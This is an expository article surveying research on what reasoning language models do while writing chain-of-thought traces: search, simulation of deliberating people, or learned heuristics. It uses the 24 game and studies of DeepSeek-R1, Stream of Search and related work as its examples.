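# Whether reasoning language models search, simulate a thinker or apply learned heuristics

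## What a reasoning trace is, and what an account of it must explain

A language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program picks one token, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before its answer. On a hard mathematics problem, the trace may run to thousands of tokens, and it tends to resemble a person's rough working, with false starts, checks and changes of plan.

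Writing a trace improves a model's answers to many hard questions, but researchers disagree about what the network is doing as it writes. On the search view, the model uses the trace to explore alternative solution paths, evaluate them and choose among them. On the simulation view, the model produces the text that a deliberating person or group would produce, and doing so improves its answers. On the heuristics view, each step is a learned response to cues in the context, and no general procedure governs the sequence. These views lead to different predictions about how models fail, and they call for different ways of looking inside the network.

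### How a model writes a trace

Essentially all large language models in use are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention updates each vector with information from earlier tokens, and a second operation then transforms each vector separately. One run through the stack, called a forward pass, has a fixed number of sequential layers and yields one token. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) points out that the forward computation is deterministic, and that chance enters only when the program draws a token from the probability distribution it produces.

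Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the whole process as a recursion:

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

Here S(0) is the user's input, M runs one forward pass and samples a token, and ⊕ appends that token to the sequence. The loop runs until the answer is complete. Only the sequence S passes from one round to the next. Engineers do store some internal vectors to save time, but the network could recompute them all from the tokens.

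### Why writing adds computation

A forward pass is good at calculations that can be split up and done in parallel. It is limited in serial calculations, where each step needs the result of the one before, because it has a fixed number of layers. Writing tokens offers a way around this limit, since a result from the last layer can become a token that enters the first layer of the next pass. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind estimates that a model with about 50 layers can carry out about 100 serial steps in one pass and about 100,000 over a trace of 1,000 tokens.

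*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes this point formally for transformers of fixed depth whose arithmetic has a fixed number of digits. Without a trace, such a network can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, which are those that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve. With T intermediate tokens, it can compute any function that a circuit of T gates computes. If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the network is still limited to AC⁰. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that an idealised transformer with polynomially many intermediate tokens can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time.

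Li and colleagues also trained transformers on four tasks. The transformers learned modular addition, which parallelises well, without a trace. The other three tasks, composing permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating a circuit, are thought to be serial. On these, transformers without a trace needed great depth or failed altogether, while those with a trace succeeded once their depth passed a small threshold.

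These results are about capacity. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves bounds of the same kind and notes that they do not directly imply that a transformer can learn to use intermediate steps well. The results also do not favour any of the three views, since a search, an imitation of a thinker and a chain of cue-driven responses would all benefit from more serial steps.

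*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) defines reasoning as a search-like procedure in which both the next step and when to stop depend on the intermediate states. It argues that a single forward pass is ill-suited to this procedure and that a trace makes it possible. The definition is broad enough to include a sequence of learned responses, provided each depends on the text so far, even if the model never compares alternatives. The search view makes the stronger claim that the model does compare alternatives and that these comparisons guide the result, so the definition alone does little to settle whether that view is correct.

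### What training rewards, and what it leaves free

Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces the base model. Reasoning training comes next and relies mainly on outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct final answer without grading the content of the trace.

The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, started from a base model and gave it no worked examples of reasoning. For each question the model produced 16 outputs. A rule-based checker scored each one for the correctness of its final answer and for its format, which required the reasoning to stand between two markers. The algorithm then compared each output's reward r with the rewards of its group and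 computed an advantage:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, all 16 outputs are properly formatted, and 4 of them are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct output has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The advantage applies to the whole output, so a decisive insight and a pointless digression in the same correct output receive the same credit.

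The wording of the trace can therefore be elegant, garbled or irrelevant, as long as the answer is right. Two things limit this freedom. The base model has learned from human writing, so its first traces resemble human writing, and the training objective includes a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which Guo and colleagues replaced every 400 steps. Even so, R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

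DeepSeek constrained the reasoning of the successor model, DeepSeek-R1, more than that of R1-Zero. It began by training the model on thousands of examples of conversational, human-style reasoning, and it added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language, which slightly reduced performance. The reward model for helpfulness scored only the final summary, but the one for harmlessness also scored the trace. R1-Zero's traces can therefore fairly be called "ungraded", though the term applies only approximately to R1's.

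Any account of the trace has to explain two changes in R1-Zero during training. Its average score on the AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% while its outputs grew steadily longer. Its style also changed. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent, and Guo and colleagues print an example in which the model breaks off in the middle of an equation with "Wait, wait" and starts again from the top. They take this as a sign that the model had learned to rethink. The example establishes only that rewarding correct answers made this kind of sentence more common, although nobody had asked for it. The three views disagree, among other things, about whether such a sentence functions as its English meaning suggests.

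### Tokens as state

Levy and colleagues describe the trace in a way that all three views can accept. They ask the reader to imagine a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was on entering the room. Between resets, the person can read the board and add one word. The person would write down intermediate results, do several sums mentally before noting the outcome, and perhaps use private abbreviations. A visitor reading the board afterwards could easily misunderstand it. The person corresponds to the network, each ten-second interval to a forward pass, and the words on the board to the trace. Unlike a human scratchpad, which supplements the writer's memory, the tokens are the only memory the model has between passes.

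State over Tokens treats the trace as the stored state of a computation, meaning the information the next step needs. Unlike a log, a state does not record how the previous step came about, and different computations can arrive at the same state.

The Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in counting problems, make the difference concrete. The sequence begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number is a sum of products of the earlier ones, so that

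42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1.

A simple function receives the numbers so far and returns the next one. When called repeatedly, it outputs 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42. The function needs all the earlier numbers to compute 42, but the list shows none of the multiplications, and few people would call it an explanation of how the function obtained 42.

Levy and colleagues then vary the function. One version computes two numbers per call and writes down only the second, which halves the written record. Another adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts 10 from every number it reads. It writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which makes no sense to an outsider but works for the function. In principle, a model could likewise use a phrase such as "I need to reconsider" as a code for something else.

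That argument concerns what is possible. How far trained models actually depart from the ordinary meaning of their words is an empirical question. Levy and colleagues give a reason to expect only limited departure, which is that pretraining on natural language may make a model more likely to compute in line with what the words mean. They also hold that existing experiments show traces to be unfaithful, meaning that reading a trace as English does not reliably reveal what determined the answer. The state account does not depend on traces being unfaithful.

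### One short trace, read three ways

The 24 game is a convenient test case. The player must make 24 from four given whole numbers, using each exactly once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and brackets. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) uses the game as a search task and requires models to list every expression they tried and its value. The model writes this list as part of its answer, and it may not match the trace that came before.

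The way to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 is 8/(3 − 8/3), because the bracket equals 1/3 and 8 divided by 1/3 is 24. The following trace is invented but typical in style.

1. 3 × 8 = 24, which leaves another 3 and another 8.
2. 24 × 3 / 8 = 9. No.
3. (8 − 3) × 3 + 8 = 23. Close, but no.
4. Wait, fractions are allowed along the way.
5. 8/3 is a bit less than 3, and 3 − 8/3 = 1/3.
6. 8 divided by 1/3 is 24.
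7. Check: two 3s and two 8s, each used once. The answer is 8/(3 − 8/3).

If the trace is a search, its lines describe a walk through a tree of possible moves. Every solution combines two numbers into one three times, so four numbers allow at most 3,888 sequences of moves. In lines 1 and 2, the model follows one branch and gives it up because 9 is not 24. It tries another in line 3. In line 4 it backtracks, which means it abandons its current attempt and returns to an earlier point, and this opens the branches that pass through fractions. It reaches the goal in line 6 and verifies it in line 7. This reading is correct only if something in the model or on the page keeps track of the untried options and how promising they are.

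The same lines also portray a person who tries the obvious product first, is annoyed by what is left over, comes within one of the target, remembers a rule and finally checks the result. On this reading, the model writes "Wait" at line 4 because a human solver would plausibly write it there, after two failures. Writing it helps the model because people who write such things often go on to something useful.

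On the heuristics reading, the model follows learned habits, without searching a tree or simulating a solver. When the numbers include a 3 and an 8 and the target is 24, it writes 3 × 8. When a result is 23, it writes "close". After two failures in a row, it is likely to write a reflection marker (a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" that signals a check or a change of approach), and after the marker it is likely to change the operation. When it finishes an expression, it checks it. Training reinforced each of these habits, and the sequence looks planned because they fit together.

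A fourth possibility is that the model memorised the answer. The mathematics magazine Plus posed this famous puzzle in *3 3 8 8 puzzle* (March 2001) and published the solution in *3 3 8 8* (2001). Math is Fun's *24 from 8,8,3,3 Puzzle* also works through it step by step. Training data drawn from large parts of the web very probably includes the solution, 8/(3 − 8/3), so the model could have produced the answer without using lines 1 to 4. Nwadike and colleagues describe memorisation as recall that typically survives only small changes in wording, so this possibility could be tested with numbers that nobody has written about.

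Even with unfamiliar numbers, a trace that succeeds at the first attempt fits all three readings equally well. *RLPE* (2026), a paper on teaching models to write prompts, prints one such trace for the numbers 2, 2, 13 and 7, and notes that the verifier never sees it. The model adds 13 and 7, then 2, then 2 again, and stops at 24. Problems that make a model abandon its first idea are more informative.

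### Procedure and circuitry

The question of what a model is doing combines three questions. The first is what it computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. In the puzzle, it maps four numbers to an expression worth 24. The second is what procedure it uses, meaning which intermediate states it passes through, in what order, and what determines each move. The third is which circuitry runs the procedure, meaning which layers and attention operations carry out a given step. An answer to one of these questions does not determine the answers to the others. For example, the Catalan functions above all return 42 but use different procedures.

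The three views compete when they make claims about procedure. For the move from line 3 to line 4, the search view requires that the model represented division as an untried option and chose it based on some estimate of its promise. On the heuristics view, the failures on the page triggered a habit instead. If the simulation view is a claim about procedure, then a representation of a solver and the solver's state of mind should help determine the next word. At most one of these can be the main cause of the move.

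But views about different levels are compatible. A model may have learned to compute the text that a competent solver would write. A competent solver tries options and discards them, so writing that text may amount to a real search. The forward pass that proposes each option may use only learned associations between numbers. All three descriptions would then be true, each at a different level. So evidence counts against a view only at the level where the view makes its claim. For instance, finding a crude heuristic inside one forward pass does not refute the claim that the model searches over hundreds of passes.

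### What researchers can observe

Models with open weights, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, show the full trace. *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) describes the trace in gpt-oss as ordinary text, with special tokens marking where it begins and ends and a parser sending it to a separate stream. The leading closed models show users at most a summary of the trace, which Ronacher presumes is written by a second, simpler model. Such a summary is poor evidence because it may omit the false starts and hesitations on which the three views disagree. Outsiders also cannot see a closed model's internal activations (the vectors it computes in each layer). Experiments on full traces and activations therefore require an open model or the developer's cooperation, and applying their results to the strongest closed models is an extrapolation.

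Resampling is one of a few basic tools that researchers often use when they have the necessary access. They fix the trace up to some point and generate many continuations to see how the distribution of answers changes. If far more continuations succeed from just after line 4 than from just before it, line 4 mattered.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from the model's activations. It could test, for example, whether a plan to divide is already detectable at line 3. Steering adds a direction to the activations during generation to strengthen or weaken a behaviour such as backtracking. A sparse autoencoder feature is a direction in activation space, found by an auxiliary network, that tends to be active for one recognisable kind of content, such as expressions of doubt.

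Interpretability researchers developed most of their methods for single forward passes, taking the preceding text as given. The Google DeepMind team points out that this approach suits a trace poorly. The pass that prints the final answer probably just copies it from a few lines earlier, and the hard part may have come before that, in doing the calculation, choosing a new approach or writing "Wait".

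## The case that the trace is a search over solution paths

A chess program searches in the literal sense. It takes a position, generates the legal moves, estimates how good each resulting position is and selects which to examine further. On the search view, a reasoning model does much the same with partial solutions to a problem. But "search" can also loosely mean any kind of trial and error, so the term must be defined before the claim can be tested.

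### The parts of a search

A search works on states, which are partial solutions. In the 24 game, a state is the set of numbers still to combine. A move turns one state into another, for example by multiplying two of the numbers. An evaluation estimates whether a state is likely to lead to a solution. The search also needs a rule for choosing what to try next and a rule for stopping. The form of tree search that strong game-playing programs use also passes values back, so if a line of play turns out badly, the program lowers its estimate of the move that began it.

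Simpler search procedures omit some of these parts. Breadth-first search examines every state one move from the start, then every state two moves away, and so on. Depth-first search follows one path to its end, then returns to the most recent state with an untried move. Neither needs an evaluation, although both waste less effort with one.

The invented trace for the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 shows some parts of a search. The other parts, if they exist, would have to be inside the network.

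| Part | What the trace shows | What would have to be internal |
|---|---|---|
| State | "leaves another 3 and another 8" | Any record of untried states |
| Move | 8/3, then 3 − 8/3 | Moves the model considered and did not write |
| Evaluation | "No"; "Close, but no" | An estimate of whether a state can still lead to 24 |
| What to try next | "Wait, fractions are allowed" | The comparison of this option with others |
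| Stopping | The check in the last line | The degree of confidence that suffices |
| Values passed back | Nothing | A lower estimate for starting with 3 × 8 |

The model's written remark that a result is "close" is of little use in judging progress towards 24. An expression that equals 23 is only one away from the target but doesn't help reach it, while 1/3 and 8 look far from 24 even though 8 divided by 1/3 is 24. If the model is searching well, it must be evaluating its options in some better way than the one it writes down.

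### A model that learned to write out a search

Language models can learn to search in text. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer from scratch on Countdown, a version of the 24 game in which the target varies. Conventional programs generated the training text by running 12 variants of breadth-first and depth-first search and recording each search, including its mistakes, as a string. Only about 57% of the 500,000 strings reached the target. A second model of the same size learned from 500,000 solutions without mistakes.

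One of the strings in the paper makes 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44, a puzzle with a clean solution of three lines. The string begins with five possible first moves, including 74 − 44 = 30, then lists five further moves from each of the resulting states. One of the moves after 74 − 44 = 30 is 36 − 24 = 12, which leaves 30 and 12. The string still continues through the other states and returns to this pair only after listing 30 states in all. It then subtracts 12 from 30 and records that it has reached the goal.

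On new sets of numbers, the model trained on searches solved 51.27% of the problems, compared with 25.73% for the model trained on clean solutions. The search-trained model did slightly worse than the average of the programs that produced its training text, but those programs were given correct arithmetic results, while the model had to do its own arithmetic and made about two errors per search. It also did not simply copy one program, since the overlap between the states it visited and those visited by a given program ranged from 0.27 to 0.57, where 1 means the same states.

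Gandhi and colleagues wrote out the current state, the goal, the goal checks, the backtracking and the choice of where to go next. They left out the evaluation and the pruning of poor branches because they expected the model to form its own versions and improve them with training. So even when a model is built to search openly, its trace doesn't show the evaluation and pruning that determine how well the search goes.

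After further training that rewarded correct answers, the models solved about 36% of a set of problems that the programs had failed to solve when generating the data. They also solved about 4% of a harder set that none of the programs could solve. Gandhi and colleagues took this as some evidence of new search strategies. The experiment shows that a transformer trained only on searches can carry out a search in text. Reasoning models learn from ordinary writing and from rewards for correct answers, so extending the result to them requires further argument.

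### The argument from missing thoughts

Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, supply that argument. It begins with what textbooks leave out. A published solution consists of steps s₁ to sₙ and an answer a. For an easy problem, the steps are roughly how a person finds the answer. For a hard problem, the person first has a series of exploratory thoughts z₁ to z_K, which the publication omits:

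question → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, sₙ, a)

Xiang and colleagues use the example of the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, about a line that rotates around one point of a set until it meets another. The solution needs no advanced knowledge and fits into a few sentences, yet only a handful of more than 600 participants found it. It starts by choosing a line that divides the points roughly in half, but the reason for this choice becomes clear only when the proof considers how the line moves. A model trained only on published solutions must therefore learn to make the choice without seeing the thoughts that led to it. Xiang and colleagues call these missing thoughts the Meta Chain-of-Thought and argue that they are the record of a search.

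The argument also requires that checking a solution be easier than finding one, since otherwise exploring many candidates would help little. To test this, Xiang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics and gave it 500 problems. When the model always chose the most probable next token, it solved about 40%. When it made 64 attempts at each problem, at least one attempt was correct for close to 85%, so it could often produce a correct solution that it did not produce first. However, the 85% figure relies on an answer key to identify the correct attempt. It shows how much perfect evaluation would help, but not whether the model can evaluate its own attempts that well.

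In the framework of Xiang and colleagues, the state is the question together with the steps so far, and the move is the next step. A model then needs two abilities to carry out any tree search: it must be able to abandon an attempt that is making no progress, and to return to an earlier state with better prospects. Both depend on a value for each state. Xiang and colleagues estimated this value by letting a model finish the solution many times:

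value of a state = correct completions / all completions

They used 128 completions per state. A single tree for one mathematics problem used up to 20 million tokens and cost about $100, and the method works only if the correct answer is already known. They propose converting such searches into text and training a model on them, so that it learns to explore within a single trace. The model then has access to all its earlier attempts, which it lacks when it samples solutions independently.

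### How well real traces fit

Reasoning models write longer traces for harder problems, which is one reason to think the trace is a search over solution paths. On a set of competition problems, OpenAI's o1 models used about as many tokens as human-written solutions at the lowest level of difficulty and many more at higher levels. Older models wrote solutions of roughly human length at every level.

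Nwadike and colleagues give a theoretical reason for traces to vary in length. They define reasoning as a search-like procedure in which the chain of steps s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), … may end early or late, depending on the input. A trace restricted to exactly three or five steps could not implement this procedure, because harder inputs need more steps. They see a precedent in John Locke, who described reasoning as bringing in intermediate ideas to discover an agreement that the mind is searching for.

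Longer traces on harder problems are weak evidence for search in the stronger sense, though. People also write more when a problem is hard, so a model simulating a thinker would too. A learned habit of trying something else after each failure would also produce more text when there are more failures.

The second observation comes from Xiang and colleagues, who compared the traces of several models on one mathematics problem. The o1 trace changes direction abruptly, returns to the same points and repeats itself, much like text they had generated with an actual tree search. DeepSeek-R1's trace flows more smoothly and includes frequent checks. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking tends to attempt a whole solution and, if it fails, start again from the beginning. In their example, it solved the problem correctly and then solved it again from scratch. Xiang and colleagues infer that o1's training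 probably included examples of search, but they do not claim that it runs a tree search when it answers.

For DeepSeek's models, the developer's own account makes that inference doubtful. R1-Zero's traces came to include restarts although DeepSeek gave it no worked examples. Guo and colleagues also tried explicit tree search while developing R1, but list it among their unsuccessful attempts. They guided the search with a value model and used the resulting solutions as training data for the next round. They report that text allows far more continuations than chess allows moves, and that the search could get stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning when they capped the number of branches. They also found it hard to train a value model precise enough to guide every step.

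If R1 searches, it learned to do so from rewards for correct answers, and its search need not take the form of a tree. R1 may search this way, which would explain why such training lengthens the trace. But a trace's resemblance to a search log cannot establish that R1 searches, since a model could produce text that looks like a search without comparing solution paths.

The Stream of Search results also suggest caution about how much reinforcement learning discovers. Xiang and colleagues, including Gandhi, note that it made the Countdown model more accurate and efficient, but that the model only matched conventional search programs. They leave open whether the limit comes from the task, the training data or the scale.

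### What a written search can afford

The length of a trace limits how much of a search it can contain. Suppose that a model has 33,000 tokens and needs 10 tokens to write down a state. It can then write 3,300 states. If every state allows three moves, the number of states within seven moves of the start is

3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729 + 2,187 = 3,279.

The budget is therefore enough to search seven moves deep. The eighth level alone has 6,561 states, about twice the total that fits in the budget. Ten tokens per state is also a low figure. The strings in Stream of Search use several times as many, and searches with five input numbers can run to 60,000 tokens. Even the 24 game, with its 3,888 possible sequences of moves, has up to 4,572 states, which would take about 46,000 tokens at ten tokens each unless the model recognises that many of the states are equivalent.

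Difficult mathematical problems take far more than seven steps, with far more than three possible continuations at each. A model that solves them by searching has to ignore nearly all of the tree, so it must have learned to pick out the few states worth writing down, or it must compare options inside a forward pass without writing them.

The deeper the problems a model can solve, the more its success depends on good judgement at each step and the less on visible exploration, which is awkward for the search view. A model that evaluated every step perfectly would never backtrack. Its trace would be a series of correct first choices, which is also what the heuristics view describes.

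A second calculation, from *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, covers a model that has all the tokens it needs but sometimes overlooks a branch. If the model keeps the right branch with probability q at each step, and only one path of n steps leads to a solution, it succeeds with probability qⁿ. With q = 0.95, the probability of success falls from about 36% for 20 steps to about 5% for 60.

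If there are m solutions, the paper's formula becomes

probability of success = 1 − (1 − qⁿ)ᵐ.

With ten solutions, the same model succeeds about 99% of the time at 20 steps and about 38% at 60. It would therefore look almost perfect on a benchmark of moderately long problems with many solutions, and its weakness would show only on longer ones. The formula somewhat overestimates success because it treats the solutions as independent, whereas real solutions often share their first steps.

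In another respect it is pessimistic, because it assumes that the model never returns to a branch it has overlooked. If the model later corrected half of its omissions, q would rise to 0.975 and success on a single path to about 60% at 20 steps and 22% at 60. On the search view, this improvement is the main benefit of backtracking, and a model that backtracks at the wrong times should fail in recognisable ways.

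### Leaving a good line too early

A search that rates good states too low will abandon them. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) calls this underthinking, where a model drops a promising line of reasoning too early. The study tested DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's open model QwQ-32B-Preview on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions. On average, wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones and contained about five times as many changes of approach.

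These figures do not show that changing approach causes the errors, because hard problems produce more wrong answers and also give a model more reason to change approach. Separating the effect of switching from the effect of difficulty requires intervening at the point where the model switches.

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with four open models in *SteadyThought*. They divided each trace into lines of thought. A new line began at a paragraph break if the next paragraph opened with a phrase such as "alternatively", or if the model was highly uncertain about its next token on both sides of the break. They then gave the model the question and one line of thought and made it continue to an answer, while suppressing words such as "wait", "but" and "however". If the answer was correct, they counted the line as promising. They then trained the model to prefer this continuation to the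 original one, in which it had switched to another line.

On three sets of mathematics problems and one of programming problems, the trained models used 19% to 35% fewer tokens on average, and their accuracy rose by 1.9 to 4.0 percentage points. A cruder method, which only makes switching words less probable for a while after each new thought, raised accuracy by at most 1.8 points and hardly shortened the traces. The benefit therefore seems to come from teaching the model which lines of reasoning to keep, as we would expect if the model was searching over solution paths but judging them poorly.

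The traces could also have become shorter because the training taught the models to persist with a line of thought even when it was wrong. To check for this, Peng and colleagues collected cases in which a model's first line of thought was wrong and made the models continue from there. Models that had learned to persist regardless should have recovered less often after the training. Instead, the smallest model went from 13.2% to 20.3% correct, and an 8-billion-parameter model from 23.5% to 26.6%. The training problems were all in English, but the two models also wrote 38% and 58% fewer tokens on Chinese mathematics problems and became slightly more accurate. The models had therefore learned something more general than avoiding certain English words.

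In this procedure, a correct continuation does not prove that a line of thought was promising, because the model might have solved the problem from the question alone. The main results therefore support only the conclusion that these models often switch when continuing would have worked as well or better. Poor evaluation of states would explain this, and so would a learned tendency to start again when uncertain, which better training weakened.

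### Wandering and rumination

A conventional search program keeps a list of the states it has visited and the forks it still has to return to. The strings in Stream of Search number every state, which serves as a substitute for this list. A reasoning trace normally has no such labels, so the model must recover its position from a long stretch of prose. If the trace is a search, the model should sometimes lose track of its position.

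"Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers" documents failures of this kind. It calls an exploration systematic if every move is legal, if it reaches a solution and if every state either helps to reach a solution or rules out an alternative. In one attempt at the 24 game, with the numbers 12, 13, 2 and 8, a model tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 again and again before it found an answer. In another, the model repeated the same loop 90 times until the token budget ran out. In other attempts, models backtracked to the wrong branching point, skipped whole parts of the problem or reused numbers that were no longer available.

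The study measured coverage by having six models list every distinct ordering of a list that may contain repeated elements. The models ranged from an open one with 8 billion parameters to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3. All found a smaller share of the orderings as the number of orderings grew, and the share fell faster for the smaller models. This is good evidence that the models of early 2025 did not search exhaustively and keep reliable records.

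The listing task is weaker evidence about selective search. Most problems need only one solution, and a good searcher deliberately skips most possibilities, but the task penalizes every omission. Some lists are also too long for even a perfectly systematic model to finish within its output limit. Seven different items have 5,040 orderings, which would take about 50,000 tokens at 10 tokens each, and the smaller open models could write at most 32,768.

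In a related failure called rumination, the model keeps returning to framings of the problem that it has already worked through. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that DeepSeek-R1 ruminates persistently and that this hinders it from exploring anything new. The R1 trace that Xiang and colleagues examined also repeats steps with the same meaning.

Some repetition is compatible with search. It makes sense to check a result by a second route when the first may contain an error, and a tree search can itself generate several branches that differ only in wording. Xiang and colleagues found this kind of repetition in the text of their own tree search, which backtracked repeatedly even from states with the highest possible value. They attributed this to a setting that rewards exploration. But a search that keeps track of failed options should return to them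 less often as the trace goes on. If R1 revisits a formulation just as readily after it has failed, then the written failure has not lowered the model's estimate of that option, and the trace lacks one of the features that distinguish tree search from trial and error.

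## The case that the trace simulates people deliberating

People often redo failed calculations, doubt correct ones and return to ideas they have already rejected. If a reasoning model writes what a deliberating person would write, its trace should contain this kind of rumination along with checks and changes of plan. The simulation view also holds that writing this way improves the answers, so a resemblance in style is not enough to establish it.

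### Three meanings of "simulation"

The word "simulation" covers three activities, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A model imitates a thinker if it produces the text a person would write while working on the problem. It stages a discussion if its text contains several perspectives that question and correct one another, even if the speakers are unnamed. It models the problem if it works out step by step how a situation changes, for example by following a rotating line from one point to the next or by tracing a program line by line.

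The simulation view is about people, so it concerns only imitation and staged discussion. Modelling the problem doesn't favour this view over search or learned heuristics. A chess program models the board whenever it plays out a move, and a learned heuristic could update the description of a situation just as well.

Line 4 of the invented trace for the 24 game, "Wait, fractions are allowed along the way", could come from the same solver who wrote the first three lines or from a second speaker objecting to that solver.

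### From text prediction to role play

The idea is older than reasoning models. In September 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus published "Simulators", an essay about OpenAI's GPT language models. Earlier writers on AI safety had mostly discussed three designs: an agent that pursues a goal unaided, a genie that carries out an order and waits for the next, and an oracle that answers questions. *Janus' simulators* recounts janus's argument that GPT fits none of these designs and instead predicts text by taking on whatever character the text so far suggests.

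On this view, the network is like the laws of physics, and the characters are like the objects that move according to them. The network extends the text one token at a time, and a character lasts as long as the text continues it. These characters, which Janus called simulacra, can have goals or firm opinions even if the network has neither.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan and colleagues, compares a chatbot to an actor in improvised theatre rather than one who has studied a part in advance. At each point, the language model maintains a distribution over all the characters that fit the conversation so far, without committing to one. The distribution narrows as the conversation continues.

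This suggests that the opening lines of a reasoning trace don't determine what kind of solver the model is simulating, so continuations sampled from the same point could read like the work of a careful solver or a hasty one. A careless opening should make a careless continuation more likely, even if the opening contains no mistakes.

Both works describe models that learned mainly to predict text. A reasoning model has also been trained with outcome-based reinforcement learning, which doesn't reward sounding human. Critics of the simulation view can therefore argue that the model began by predicting what a person would write next but was later trained to write whatever leads to the right answer. R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese supports this argument, since few people reason on paper that way.

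Proponents reply that reinforcement learning has to work with text the model already produces. Suppose that 90% of a base model's outputs go straight to an answer and are right 10% of the time, while the other 10% read like a patient person checking the work and are right 50% of the time. If training kept only the correct outputs and the model then matched their proportions, the patient style would rise from 10% to 36% of outputs after one round and to about 74% after two. Training would have made dominant a kind of character that the base model could already produce. Alexander (2023), in *Janus' simulators*, similarly regards a chatbot trained on human ratings of its answers as still a simulator, now fixed in the role of a helpful assistant.

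This explains why the traces still sound human. But it also implies that habits now survive because they succeed rather than because they resemble people's. After many rounds of training, the dominant character may do things that no person does. The claim that the model simulates a thinker would then predict little more than the claim that it does what works. The simulation view is worth testing only if it includes the stronger claim that the human or social form of the text itself helps the model succeed.

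### Signs of a discussion in a single trace

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that reasoning models do better because their traces imitate an exchange between perspectives that differ in personality and expertise. They leave open whether the model simulates a group or a single mind that imagines one.

The study tested DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and four ordinary instruction-tuned models on the same 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction-following. Of the four instruction-tuned models, DeepSeek-V3 shares a base model with R1, and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct shares one with QwQ-32B.

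Another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then read each trace and counted four conversational behaviours. Kim and colleagues recorded whether each behaviour appeared more than once in a trace and compared the models on the same problems, adjusting for trace length. The differences below are in percentage points.

| Behaviour | Typical wording | R1 compared with V3 | QwQ-32B compared with Qwen-2.5-32B |
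|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | "What if…? Then…" | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Perspective shift | A move to another idea or approach | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | "No, actually…" | None listed | +29.3 |
| Reconciliation | "Combining these insights…" | +19.1 | +34.4 |

The differences are large, and the adjustment makes it unlikely that they arise merely because reasoning models write more. Model size doesn't explain them either, since the instruction-trained models rarely showed the behaviours at any size from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. But Kim and colleagues don't list conflict of perspectives, the behaviour most typical of a debate, among the significant differences for R1.

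A second count used a scheme that the social psychologist Robert Bales devised for studying small groups. R1 asked for information, opinions or suggestions 18.9 points more often than V3. It also expressed disagreement and tension 16.2 points more often, and agreement and other positive reactions 27.8 points more often. The instruction-trained models mostly gave information and opinions without asking for any. R1 showed most of these behaviours more often on harder problems.

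Kim and colleagues also had Gemini divide each trace among its implied speakers and fill in a short personality questionnaire for each one. In R1's trace for a chemistry problem, Gemini found five perspectives, including a sceptical checker and someone who recalls similar reactions. In a trace about rewording the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", it found seven. The implied speakers in R1's traces differed from one another more in agreeableness and neuroticism than those in V3's traces did, and less in conscientiousness.

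### What the labels can establish

The labels are fairly consistent across judges. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Gemini's counts agreed with a human rater's at 0.86 for conflicts of perspective, but only 0.63 for questions and answers. Gemini's agreement with a second language model, GPT-5.2, averaged 0.86 across the four behaviours.

Kim and colleagues tested Gemini on transcripts of 1,196 public debates from which they had removed the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers had a correlation of 0.86 with the true number, and it assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. All of these debates had between two and eight participants, so the test doesn't show how often Gemini would mistake one person who keeps changing their mind for several speakers. The most relevant control would be transcripts of single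 people solving problems aloud.

Shu, Huang and colleagues (2025), by contrast, describe this kind of trace as a monologue. In *DialogueReason*, they treat QwQ-32B as a typical monologue reasoner, blame its weaknesses on the lack of separate roles, and use reinforcement learning to train it to write explicit dialogues. The two descriptions are compatible because Shu and colleagues mean a text with separate agents, while Kim and colleagues mean perspectives that a reader can infer. The number of voices in a trace therefore depends heavily on the definition.

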